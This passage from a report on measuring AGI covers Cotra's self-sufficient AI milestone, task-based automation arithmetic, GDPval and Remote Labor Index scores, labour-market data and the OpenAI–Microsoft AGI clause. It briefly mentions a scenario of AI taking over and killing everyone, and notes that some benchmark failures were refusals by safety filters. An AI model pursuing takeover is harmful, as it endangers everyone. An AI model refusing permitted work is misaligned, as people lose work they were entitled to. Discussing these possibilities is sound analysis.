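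Cotra wrote that "AGI" now "practically begs to be watered down", and she tries to avoid the word. She gave 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, an example from a panel she had sat on. Some panellists expected that within five years AI would do everything the best human experts can do, but also that it would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten. When she asked about the apparent tension, they retreated to the view that AGI more or less existed already.

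Cotra's post proposes a completely self-sufficient AI population as a milestone that is harder to weaken. The population would consist of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could make copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. It would have to repair the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips and build somewhere to put them. She thought that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

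Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debated that forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years. They disagreed largely about robots. Cotra thought humanoid robots were of little use mainly because the AI controlling them was not good enough. Lee thought that their hands were too crude, and that they broke down too often and cost too much to repair. He also doubted that AI systems would have the unwritten knowledge of the people who keep chip factories running. Cotra replied that companies would have a strong financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

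Self-sufficiency is clearer than "most economically valuable work", but it measures something different. AI could meet the obsolescence criterion by taking over most paid work, yet not be self-sufficient because it still depended on a few thousand technicians to repair chip factories. A self-sufficient AI population would not need hairdressers or marriage counsellors, so it might be unable to do those jobs. Cotra's milestone suits her purpose of judging whether AI could survive a takeover in which it killed everyone, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen to jobs.

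### Half of what? The unit of work

*Impacts of machine learning on work* treats a job as "an aggregation of tasks", some of which are much easier to automate than others. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks that take the same time and are each worth 10, so a job's output is worth 100. AI learns to do nine of the ten tasks in every job, and the price of those nine falls by 95%, from 10 to 0.5 each, so together they are worth 4.5. The tenth task still needs a person and is still worth 10, so the job's output is now worth 14.5.

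| What one counts | Share taken over by AI |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 90% |
| Complete jobs | 0% |
| Value at the old prices | 90% |
| Value at the new prices | 31% |

AI has the same abilities in every row. It can do more than half of the tasks, but it cannot do any job from start to finish. At the new prices, the one task left to people accounts for 69% of the remaining value (10 of 14.5), so someone could argue that people still do most of the economically valuable work.

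People's share is 69% if firms buy the same amount of everything as before. If firms bought three times as much of the nine cheap tasks and no more of the tenth, the share would fall to 43% (10 of 23.5). If they needed one unit of the tenth task for every unit of the others, as when someone has to sign off each report, all the quantities would rise together and the share would stay at 69%.

The 0% is also misleading because each employee has a tenth of the old work left, so a firm with ten employees could give all the remaining tasks to one of them and dismiss the other nine. AI would have made nine people unnecessary without being able to do any of their jobs completely. This illustrates Davis's point that a new technology often transforms the whole process rather than simply doing what people did.

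The choice of unit has also produced very different published estimates. *Principle #2*, an article on automation, contrasts a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which found 47% of American jobs at risk, with an OECD study three years later that put the figure at 9%. Frey and Osborne counted a high-risk occupation in full, even if it included tasks that machines could not do, while the OECD looked at the separate tasks within jobs. Here counting whole occupations gave the higher figure, the reverse of the example above, so neither unit consistently makes machines look more capable.

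The fall in prices also explains why the target can keep moving away. When a machine takes over a task, competition drives down the task's price, so it makes up a smaller share of the economy's value and the tasks machines cannot do make up a larger share. Firms and governments once paid rooms full of people to do arithmetic. Computers now do far more of it for almost nothing, and nobody thinks of it as a large share of valuable work. An AI system could improve every year while most of the value, at current prices, remained in tasks it could not yet do.

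Fixing the list of jobs and their prices at a certain date would stop the target from moving, but the list would become outdated. A list from 1800, when most Americans worked on farms, would consist mostly of farm work, and machines with no general intelligence have since made most of that labour unnecessary. A list from 2018 would become outdated too, though more slowly. Updating the list keeps it relevant but moves the target further away. This need not continue forever. Pacific Standard's *The Future of Work* argues that automation will create new jobs but that machines will be able to do many of these too. If AI learned new work as quickly as people did, the set of jobs that only people could do would not keep growing.

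### Comparative advantage

Even if AI were better than people at everything, people might still have jobs. *Robo habilis* bases this objection on the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or inspect 10 buildings, while a person can write one report or inspect one building. The system gives up ten reports for each building it inspects, while a person gives up only one. With one hour of the system's time and ten hours of human labour, the best plan is for people to inspect ten buildings while the system writes 100 reports. If they swapped, they would still complete ten inspections but only ten reports.

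The person keeps a job in this example because the system's time is scarce. If a firm can buy another hour of it for $1, an inspection by AI costs 10 cents, and the firm will not pay a person more than 10 cents for an hour's work. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted by the Foresight Institute, says technologists expect machines eventually to do almost all jobs for less than human subsistence wages. Under comparative advantage, trade with people could still increase total output, but their wages might be too low to live on.

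A worker can therefore have a job without being necessary. The criterion should measure how much a firm would lose if she left. If the firm could replace her for 10 cents an hour, she is unnecessary in the relevant sense.

### Law, trust and cost

AI may be able to do a job long before it replaces the people who do it. For example, a law may require a qualified person to sign a prescription, or customers may not trust a machine with their savings.

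Nilsson's revised test avoids this problem by asking only whether people could automate a job, not whether they have. AI Impacts' definition of human-level AI likewise advises readers to "Think feasibility, not adoption", and Google DeepMind's levels are also based on a system's potential. But judging feasibility requires an examiner's opinion of what the system could do. This loses one of the criterion's main attractions, because an employer's decision was persuasive precisely because it did not depend on such an opinion.

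A partial solution is to look at industries where barriers to adoption are low. Cotra argues that law, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay the use of capable AI within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years. AI companies are more lightly regulated than consumer businesses, like new technology and are already trying to automate their own research. If they still need large numbers of engineers after several years with a system, it probably cannot replace engineers. This is much weaker evidence about whether it could replace nurses or builders.

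High costs are harder to dismiss as a temporary delay. Lee's example is Starship, whose small pavement robots deliver lunch. They seemed to work well when he saw them on a university campus, and he expected them to spread quickly, but six years later they were still not everywhere. He suspects that reliability, repairs and low profit margins held them back. A robot that needs a new motor every week has not made a delivery worker unnecessary, even if it can complete any single delivery. The test should therefore take running costs and repairs into account, but not legal bans.

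### Many narrow systems

Thousands of specialised programs might replace most workers without any of them being general. MIRI's cautionary example is the self-driving car. A researcher in the 1960s might well have taken one as a sign of AGI, because driving involves quick decisions in a complicated and unpredictable world. But Google built one partly by mapping almost every road in detail beforehand, a short cut that would be useless for most other jobs.

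In the abstract that Adams and colleagues reproduce, Nilsson rejects automation by special-purpose systems and calls for "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. This excludes special-purpose systems, but it adds a requirement about learning to a criterion that was supposed to depend only on results. An employer who needs a payroll clerk has no reason to care whether the same program could learn other jobs.

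Narrow systems alone also seem unlikely to make workers unnecessary. Lee observes that for most factory tasks a simple robot is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid one and can do 90% of the work, but someone still has to put a box of parts beside it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such remaining tasks, along with the unexpected problems that arise in mines and power stations. If she is right, an economy that hardly needs people will contain some general systems. Meeting the criterion would then be good evidence of generality, though not a definition of it.

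### Work that people want from people

Some customers want a person even when a machine performs just as well. AI Impacts therefore tells readers to ignore parts of a task for which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a juror. Without this exception, AI could never meet the criterion if most paid work became live music, personal care and companionship.

The exception is reasonable but hard to apply. Someone who prefers a human marriage counsellor may want someone who has been married, or may expect better advice. In a trial of counselling by text message, researchers could withhold the counsellor's identity, with the couples' consent, and compare how the couples fared. If the machine's clients did as well, any remaining preference for a person would be about identity rather than skill. The same trial would be impossible with a care assistant who helps people out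 of bed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks machines will have to be likeable to succeed in the human world. Being likeable is partly a skill, so an examiner who excluded every human preference would also excuse some real failures by machines.

### A verdict that comes too late

Anyone who waits until AI has made most workers unnecessary will recognise AGI too late to prepare for it. In its charter, OpenAI expects AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI", and dangerous abilities might appear long before a machine can do a plumber's work.

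Nilsson's fraction of jobs was meant to show progress, but it may give little warning. In the example of ten tasks, it stays at zero while AI learns nine of them, then jumps to 100% when AI learns the last. The share of tasks AI can do meanwhile rises steadily from 10% to 100%, so a government would do better to track that share. Researchers have begun to measure how much paid work AI can complete.

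Cotra suggests another gradual measure, which is how many people an AI population would still need and how much expertise those people would need. She asked Lee to imagine workers with cameras and earpieces who only followed an AI's directions. He agreed that AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, but thought it would need far more than a thousand people, perhaps tens of millions. People would still be needed, mainly for physical work, but AI would already be making all the high-level decisions.

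## How much paid work AI can now take over

In autumn 2025, two tests of AI on paid work gave very different results. On GDPval, which OpenAI built, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in nearly half of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the best system completed one freelance project in 40 to a standard a client would accept. Scores on both tests have risen steeply since, but they remain far apart.

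### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers work from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI picked the occupations with the highest total earnings among those whose tasks were at least 60% digital, weighting each task by its relevance, importance and frequency. This gave 44 occupations, including film editors, social workers and estate agents, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year.

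Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a customer. The system receives the customer's request and a price list, and must look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

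OpenAI had experts grade work on 220 of the tasks. An expert in the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from an AI, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with work that beat or tied with the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 was more accurate, but Claude produced better-looking documents and slides. Appearance clearly affected the rankings. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work, including the layout of its files, its win rate rose by five percentage points. A client would care about layout too, but probably less than about accuracy.

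By February 2026 the top score was 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison of work benchmarks for the research organisation Epoch AI. GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%. Because ties count towards the score, matching a professional means scoring somewhat above 50%. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% and score 57%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, both well above 57%.

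Newer models are harder to place. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra in September had no GDPval score. In November the company reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had gained 6.2 points over its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer assignments, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives no overall score. GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on an adaptation of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company. The gap of about 45 Elo points means that Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol. Astra took about half as many steps per task as Sol, so it may simply have put less work into each one.

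GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% does not mean it can do 84.9% of the work in these occupations, because the tasks leave out manual work, conversations with colleagues, specialised company software and knowledge that nobody has written down. The tasks also come with all the necessary background, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less of it. The score also doesn't measure how bad the failures are, which matters because an accountant would soon lose their job if 15% of their reports were disastrous, even if the rest were excellent.

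### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used whole projects that freelancers had already finished, mostly for paying clients. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, a website where clients hire them. It checked 550 projects and kept 240, with a combined price of about $144,000. The median project cost $200 and took a person 11.5 hours. One project required a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features, and another required an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments.

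The AI system receives the brief and the client's files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Manus, an AI agent that can use a computer, had the highest rate in the first results, at 2.5%, or six projects. GPT-5 managed 1.7%. Manus's six projects paid relatively little, so it would have earned only $1,720, or 1.2% of the total. Many of the failures were basic. Some files would not open, a video might last eight seconds when the client had wanted eight minutes, and a house might look different from one picture to the next. The successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

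Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. Because nearly all the work was unacceptable, this is weak evidence that they would agree about work of borderline quality. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The team did, however, recheck everything that passed.

By mid-2026 the best rate had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which gives that figure, also reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. No score appears to have been published for GPT-6 Astra or any later model.

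The test conditions improved along with the models. In the first tests, a system had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham. The 2026 systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. However, Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first systems and scored only 3.75%, so better models probably account for much of the later rise.

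The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human decisions about earlier models, then gave it work by newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. For a bathroom design project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture from an image generator that did not show the model. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and AI systems are still poor at operating 3D software.

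The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If an average attempt cost $100 and 15.8% succeeded, each acceptable project would cost about $630, slightly more than the $600 the freelancers charged on average. Someone would also have to inspect the failures. A client could avoid much of this expense by giving AI only the kinds of project it does well, such as logos, and hiring people for the rest.

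### Why GPT-5.5 scores 85% on one test and 6% on the other

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | tasks that professionals wrote, based on their jobs | projects that freelancers had completed |
| Usual output | text and office documents | designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| To pass, the AI's work must | win or tie in an expert's ranking | satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's and be acceptable to a client |
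| Score of GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Mazeika and colleagues emphasise that their test uses whole projects, while GDPval uses tasks that many professions share, such as writing and research. Preparing a quote is a small part of an account manager's job, but the earbud project includes everything the client paid for. A system has more chances to fail on a whole project because one missing animation can make the rest unacceptable.

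Project length alone does not explain the gap. In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that AI was no less likely to succeed at projects that took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music that a skilled musician writes down quickly. This is why the Center does not summarise its results as a time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete.

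The kind of output probably matters more. Brand and Burnham note that AI is generally weaker at images, sound and video than at text. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of image, sound and video work because its evaluators had to be able to view or hear the results in a web browser. It therefore excludes programming for the back end, the part of a website or app that users never see. AI is good at programming, so the automation rate for all freelance work might well be higher than 15.8%.

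The pass conditions also differ. An expert ranking two market reports may prefer the AI's because it is clearer, even if neither is good enough to send to a client. That report would fail in the Remote Labor Index. But the index is stricter than real clients in one respect, because it requires work at least as good as the freelancer's. The owner of a small café might accept a slightly worse logo for $2 instead of $200, and the freelancer would then lose the job to an AI that had failed the test.

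Neither test checks whether a system can find out what a client wants, because both supply a complete brief. A freelancer often has to ask questions and show drafts. Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores would not show that AI could replace whole professions. They expect people in those jobs to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers now do.

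### Searching for the facts

Newer tests require the system to find the relevant information itself. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. One task is to decide whether the data exposed in a security breach counts as personal data under European law. The task's folder contains documents about the breach, but also files about another client and other countries' privacy laws. A typical task takes experts about two hours, much less than a typical GDPval task. Yet the best score in February 2026, by Claude Opus 4.6, was only 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. Mercor used AI models to help make the tasks harder, which may explain part of the difference.

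The research firm SemiAnalysis released the GDPx benchmark in November 2026. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, it covers 11 fields, including software, biology, law and finance, and gives a system up to eight hours per task in a simulated workplace. In the finance test, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company, and the system has to find the facts in some 2,000 files. The best model passed 12% of the tasks overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Some failures in biology and computer security were refusals caused by safety filters. An employer would still need a person for that work, but a refusal is not evidence that the model lacks the skill.

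Scores on these tests also depend on whether unfinished work gets partial credit. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments, OpenAI reports a score of 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists a pass rate of 30.6%. The higher figure is probably the test's partial-credit score, which OpenAI used for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A system that completed seven of the ten steps in every assignment would score 70% with partial credit, but a person would still have to finish every assignment. The pass rate is therefore more relevant to whether people are still needed.

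### What employment statistics can show

Work benchmarks measure what AI can do in a test, so researchers also look for its effects on real firms and workers. The simplest measure is adoption, the share of firms that use AI. When asked the broader version of the Census Bureau's question in July 2026, 22% of US firms said they used it. A firm that uses a chatbot to edit emails counts the same as one that has automated its accounts department, so adoption could reach 100% without any employee becoming unnecessary.

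Job losses seem more directly relevant. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. It found that companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. The true number could be higher, since not every firm gives its reasons, or lower, since some firms may blame AI for unrelated cuts. Either way, the number is small for a country with more than 150 million workers.

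Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that they had found no widespread displacement, but that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Remote work could instead explain the gap, because many of the exposed jobs can be done from home and firms may have become reluctant to hire beginners they would have to train remotely. If employment fell just as much among young people in jobs that are easy to do remotely but hard for AI, AI would be a less likely cause.

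Even if AI caused the entire gap, that would not show that AI can do a junior employee's whole job, because a firm might hire fewer juniors and give the tasks AI cannot do to experienced staff.

In software development, much of the work can remain after AI takes over part of it. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of finished releases by only 30%. Programmers still have to decide what to build, check that it works and fix what does not. If those steps limit how quickly a team releases software, writing code faster makes less difference. Someone who measured only the amount of code would greatly overestimate how close AI was to replacing the team.

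Employment figures also respond slowly. Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption rates and similar statistics "lagging indicators", because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy while firms, laws and habits adjusted. Employment would lag even at a firm that stopped hiring immediately. Suppose a company has 100 clerks, 10% of whom leave each year. If it stopped hiring on the day AI could do all their work, but dismissed nobody, it would still employ 90 clerks after one year and 59 after five. Young people looking for their first job would notice the lack of openings immediately.

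### The freelance market

The effect should appear sooner in freelance work, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't advertise the job. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) ("Freelance platform data show it is getting harder for ordinary people to earn extra money") reports that Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less. The data firm Vollna examined more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found fewer new listings in 11 of 12 main categories. Listings fell by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

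These declines are larger than one might expect from the Remote Labor Index, in which even Fable 5 completed only 15.8% of projects. But the index contains relatively little writing, and clients may accept worse work if it is nearly free, as with the café's logo. Clients can also produce a draft with AI and finish it themselves, taking over part of the freelancer's job. A weak economy or a rival website may also have reduced the number of listings.

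Demand has grown elsewhere. The number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, although average income per contract fell by 13%. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. The two findings may cover different projects, and both companies benefit if freelancers believe that learning to use AI will increase their earnings.

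Huxiu also mentions an experienced marketing consultant who used AI to serve twice as many clients and raised her hourly rate by 20%. If every consultant took on twice as many clients and the total number of clients stayed the same, half of the consultants would have no work.

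## The AGI clause in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

From 2019 to April 2026, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and could lose its rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies twice changed the test or who applied it, then dropped the clause. OpenAI never declared AGI under any version of the clause.

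| Start of terms | Test for AGI | Who decided | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | almost the same wording as OpenAI's charter | OpenAI's nonprofit board | rights to AGI technology |
| 2023 | also, the ability to earn about $100 billion in profit | for the profit test, OpenAI with Microsoft's approval | rights to AGI technology |
| October 2025 | an unpublished definition | OpenAI, then an independent panel | exclusive rights, a share of revenue and access to research methods |
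| April 2026 | none | nobody | nothing |

### The board's decision

When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the clause as cancelling Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. The phrase "pre-AGI" suggests a narrower clause, under which Microsoft would keep its rights to the older models but have no right to the AGI itself.

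The contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter says "systems" instead of "a system". Under the contract's wording, a thousand narrow programs that outperform people only when taken together would probably not count. The contract is as vague as the charter about which people, which work and how to measure either.

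OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, Fortune (2024) reported. The definition includes no test, so the directors could have relied on benchmark scores, trials in real firms or their own impressions. Microsoft could presumably have sued if it disagreed, but a judge would then have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant.

*AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* explains that the clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of AGI. The clause also gave OpenAI a possible way out of the contract, and a bargaining advantage even if the board never used it. Declaring AGI early would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology from Microsoft, while Microsoft was better off with a late declaration or none.

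Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, already worried about depending on OpenAI. In an April 2022 email about investing another $10 billion, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire. IBM had used Microsoft's software in its early personal computers, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry. But OpenAI also depended on Microsoft, for money and computers, and would have put both at risk by announcing an AGI that few people believed in.

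### The $100 billion test

In 2023 the companies agreed on a test that looked much more concrete. *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’* (2024) relays a report by The Information that AGI would require a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. According to a passage that Willison quotes from the original report, the figure came from OpenAI's cap on investors' profits and was roughly the maximum total owed to the earliest investors, including Microsoft.

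The threshold therefore came from OpenAI's finances, not from a theory of intelligence. It was a sensible term for an investor to want, because it meant Microsoft would not lose the technology until OpenAI was at least capable of earning enough to pay its early investors in full.

Wired reported in 2025 that the contract called this "sufficient AGI" and required Microsoft to approve any claim to have reached it, but that OpenAI's board could still declare AGI on its own under the charter's definition.

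Past profit is easy to audit because an accountant can check invoices, bank records and costs against standard rules without having to assess intelligence. Two competent auditors should get similar figures, while two examiners testing for AGI may well disagree.

The reported test was about the *ability* to generate profit, so applying it requires a forecast. Suppose a new model makes a $10 billion profit in its first year. OpenAI might expect ten more years like it and claim to have passed, while Microsoft might disagree because it expects a competitor to release something better within three years. An auditor could confirm the first year's profit but could not determine which forecast was right.

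Even if OpenAI had already earned the money, that would be weak evidence of how general its AI was. Apple has made about $100 billion in a single year, largely by selling phones. Conversely, if two companies released equally general systems and cut their prices until they barely covered the cost of electricity, neither would make much profit, even if the systems could do most people's jobs.

Profit also depends on choices unrelated to what the system can do. OpenAI could lower its profit by hiring more researchers, or raise it by showing more advertisements. A rival's price cut could postpone "sufficient AGI" by years without changing OpenAI's technology.

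### OpenAI's five levels

TechRadar's *OpenAI has a new scale for measuring how smart their AI models* summarises a July 2024 Bloomberg report that OpenAI had divided the path to AGI into five levels. Level 1 was chatbots, including ChatGPT. Level 2, which OpenAI thought it was about to reach, was systems that could solve problems at a human level. Level 3 was agents that could act for a user, Level 4 was AI that could help with inventions, and Level 5 was AI that could do the work of an organisation.

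Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) compares OpenAI's scale to Google DeepMind's levels and to schemes for self-driving cars. DeepMind's levels depend on how many skilled adults a system outperforms, whereas OpenAI's depend on the kinds of task it can do. A system may not gain these abilities in order. For example, it might book flights reliably, which would make it a useful agent, but be poor at the mathematical problems expected at Level 2.

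It was also unclear which level was AGI. Fortune (2024) asked whether a Level 4 system that helped to invent a cure for cancer would qualify, and where superintelligence belonged. A Level 5 system could do all the work of a small insurance company but not the work of a hospital, so whether it met the contract's definition would still depend on how much other work it could do.

According to Wired, OpenAI had also drafted a paper called *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities* but did not publish it. Some of Wired's sources said the paper could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI. OpenAI said the paper was an early attempt at terminology and not a scientific research paper.

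The sources' concern is understandable. If OpenAI had published a scale that put its best model at Level 2 and AGI at Level 5, Microsoft could have cited it to dispute a declaration of AGI by the board. A precise definition would have been useful to researchers but would have limited OpenAI's freedom under the contract, a conflict that could arise even if the company was acting in good faith.

In an April 2025 court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) described AGI more loosely than in the contract, as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans", without mentioning autonomy or economic value. Taken literally, this would include a chess program. The description was only a summary in a legal argument, where the exact definition did not matter, but it shows how much the contract's definition depended on the words left out.

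### The expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to convert its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Fortune (2025) describes the negotiations, which lasted nearly a year, as the main obstacle to the conversion. The resulting deal gave Microsoft about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and made the AGI clause much less risky for Microsoft.

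OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Three other things still depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive right of its cloud service, Azure, to host the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, would last until AGI.
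- Microsoft would keep access to confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, although it would spread the payments over a longer period.

The revenue share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year, it would pay Microsoft $10 billion for each year that AGI went unrecognised. If OpenAI kept that money instead, Microsoft's 27% stake would entitle it to only $2.7 billion of the benefit, leaving it $7.3 billion worse off. OpenAI therefore still had a reason to want AGI recognised early, and Microsoft to want it recognised late.

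The new terms also gave Microsoft a small reason to prefer an early declaration. Microsoft could now pursue AGI independently, but the agreement limited how much computing power it could use if it did so with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI declared AGI. The limits were far above what developers were then using to train leading models, so they probably mattered much less than the revenue.

The panel of independent experts protected Microsoft against a premature declaration of AGI, but as the companies described the process, it could only check a declaration that OpenAI had already made. If OpenAI built AGI but preferred not to announce it, neither the panel nor Microsoft had a stated way to start the process, so the public might have heard nothing.

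The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that the companies gave no details about how they would choose the panel, and that OpenAI declined to add any. This omission was serious because the panel might split evenly if each company chose half the experts, and Microsoft would have little reason to trust the result if OpenAI chose them all. The announcement also did not include the definition of AGI the panel would apply.

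Honest experts could also have disagreed about the evidence. A panellist who relied on GDPval might have concluded that GPT-5.5 was close to AGI, while one who relied on the Remote Labor Index could have concluded that it was far from it. To prevent this, the companies would have had to agree on tests and pass marks in advance, which would have meant settling most of the definition themselves.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a livestream on the day of the announcement that the term AGI had become "hugely overloaded". He had already called it "not a super useful term" in August, according to The Decoder. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred to aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and to define the term when the time came. Such a system might be easier to recognise than AGI, but leaving its definition until the deadline creates the same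 problem that AGI had.

Four months later, on 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, and it and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it "remains the same". Amazon, Microsoft's largest rival in cloud computing, planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The companies evidently wanted to show that the new partners had not weakened Microsoft's position. OpenAI (2026) still did not publish the definition.

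### A fixed date instead of AGI

Two months later, on 27 April, the companies replaced the arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total limit, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive.

Neither company's announcement mentions AGI. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, interprets the phrase about technology progress as ending both the clause and the expert panel. Willison and Directions on Microsoft also interpret it as ending the clause. This seems right, because if OpenAI has to make the same payments whatever its technology can do, a panel's opinion about AGI no longer affects those payments.

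At $50 billion in annual revenue, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft $50 billion less under the October terms if the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027 instead of the end of 2032. The April terms removed this uncertainty by making the payments the same for either date. The companies can still disagree about how much revenue OpenAI has earned, but accountants know how to resolve such disputes.

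OpenAI could no longer end its payments to Microsoft early by achieving AGI. In return, it got a cap on the total, an end date and the freedom to sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft lost its exclusive rights but no longer had to worry about a declaration of AGI. It also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from their partnership.

OpenAI was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Investors would have struggled to value a company whose largest commercial agreement might change when a panel confirmed the arrival of AGI, which nobody had clearly defined. That may have been one reason for the new terms, although the companies said only that they wanted flexibility and certainty.

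### AGI in Musk's lawsuits

Musk, who was not a party to the contract, had also tried to use the AGI clause. He sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 29 February 2024, claiming among other things that GPT-4 had already reached AGI. If the court had agreed, GPT-4 would have been outside Microsoft's licence.

Apart from the question of AGI, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had weak evidence of a contract. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reports that Musk accused OpenAI of breaking a founding contract and cited a 2015 email from Altman as evidence. A legal expert at Boston College said a single email would fall well short of a contract. Siegler thought that if the case went to trial, a jury would in effect have to define AGI, which he found "wild".

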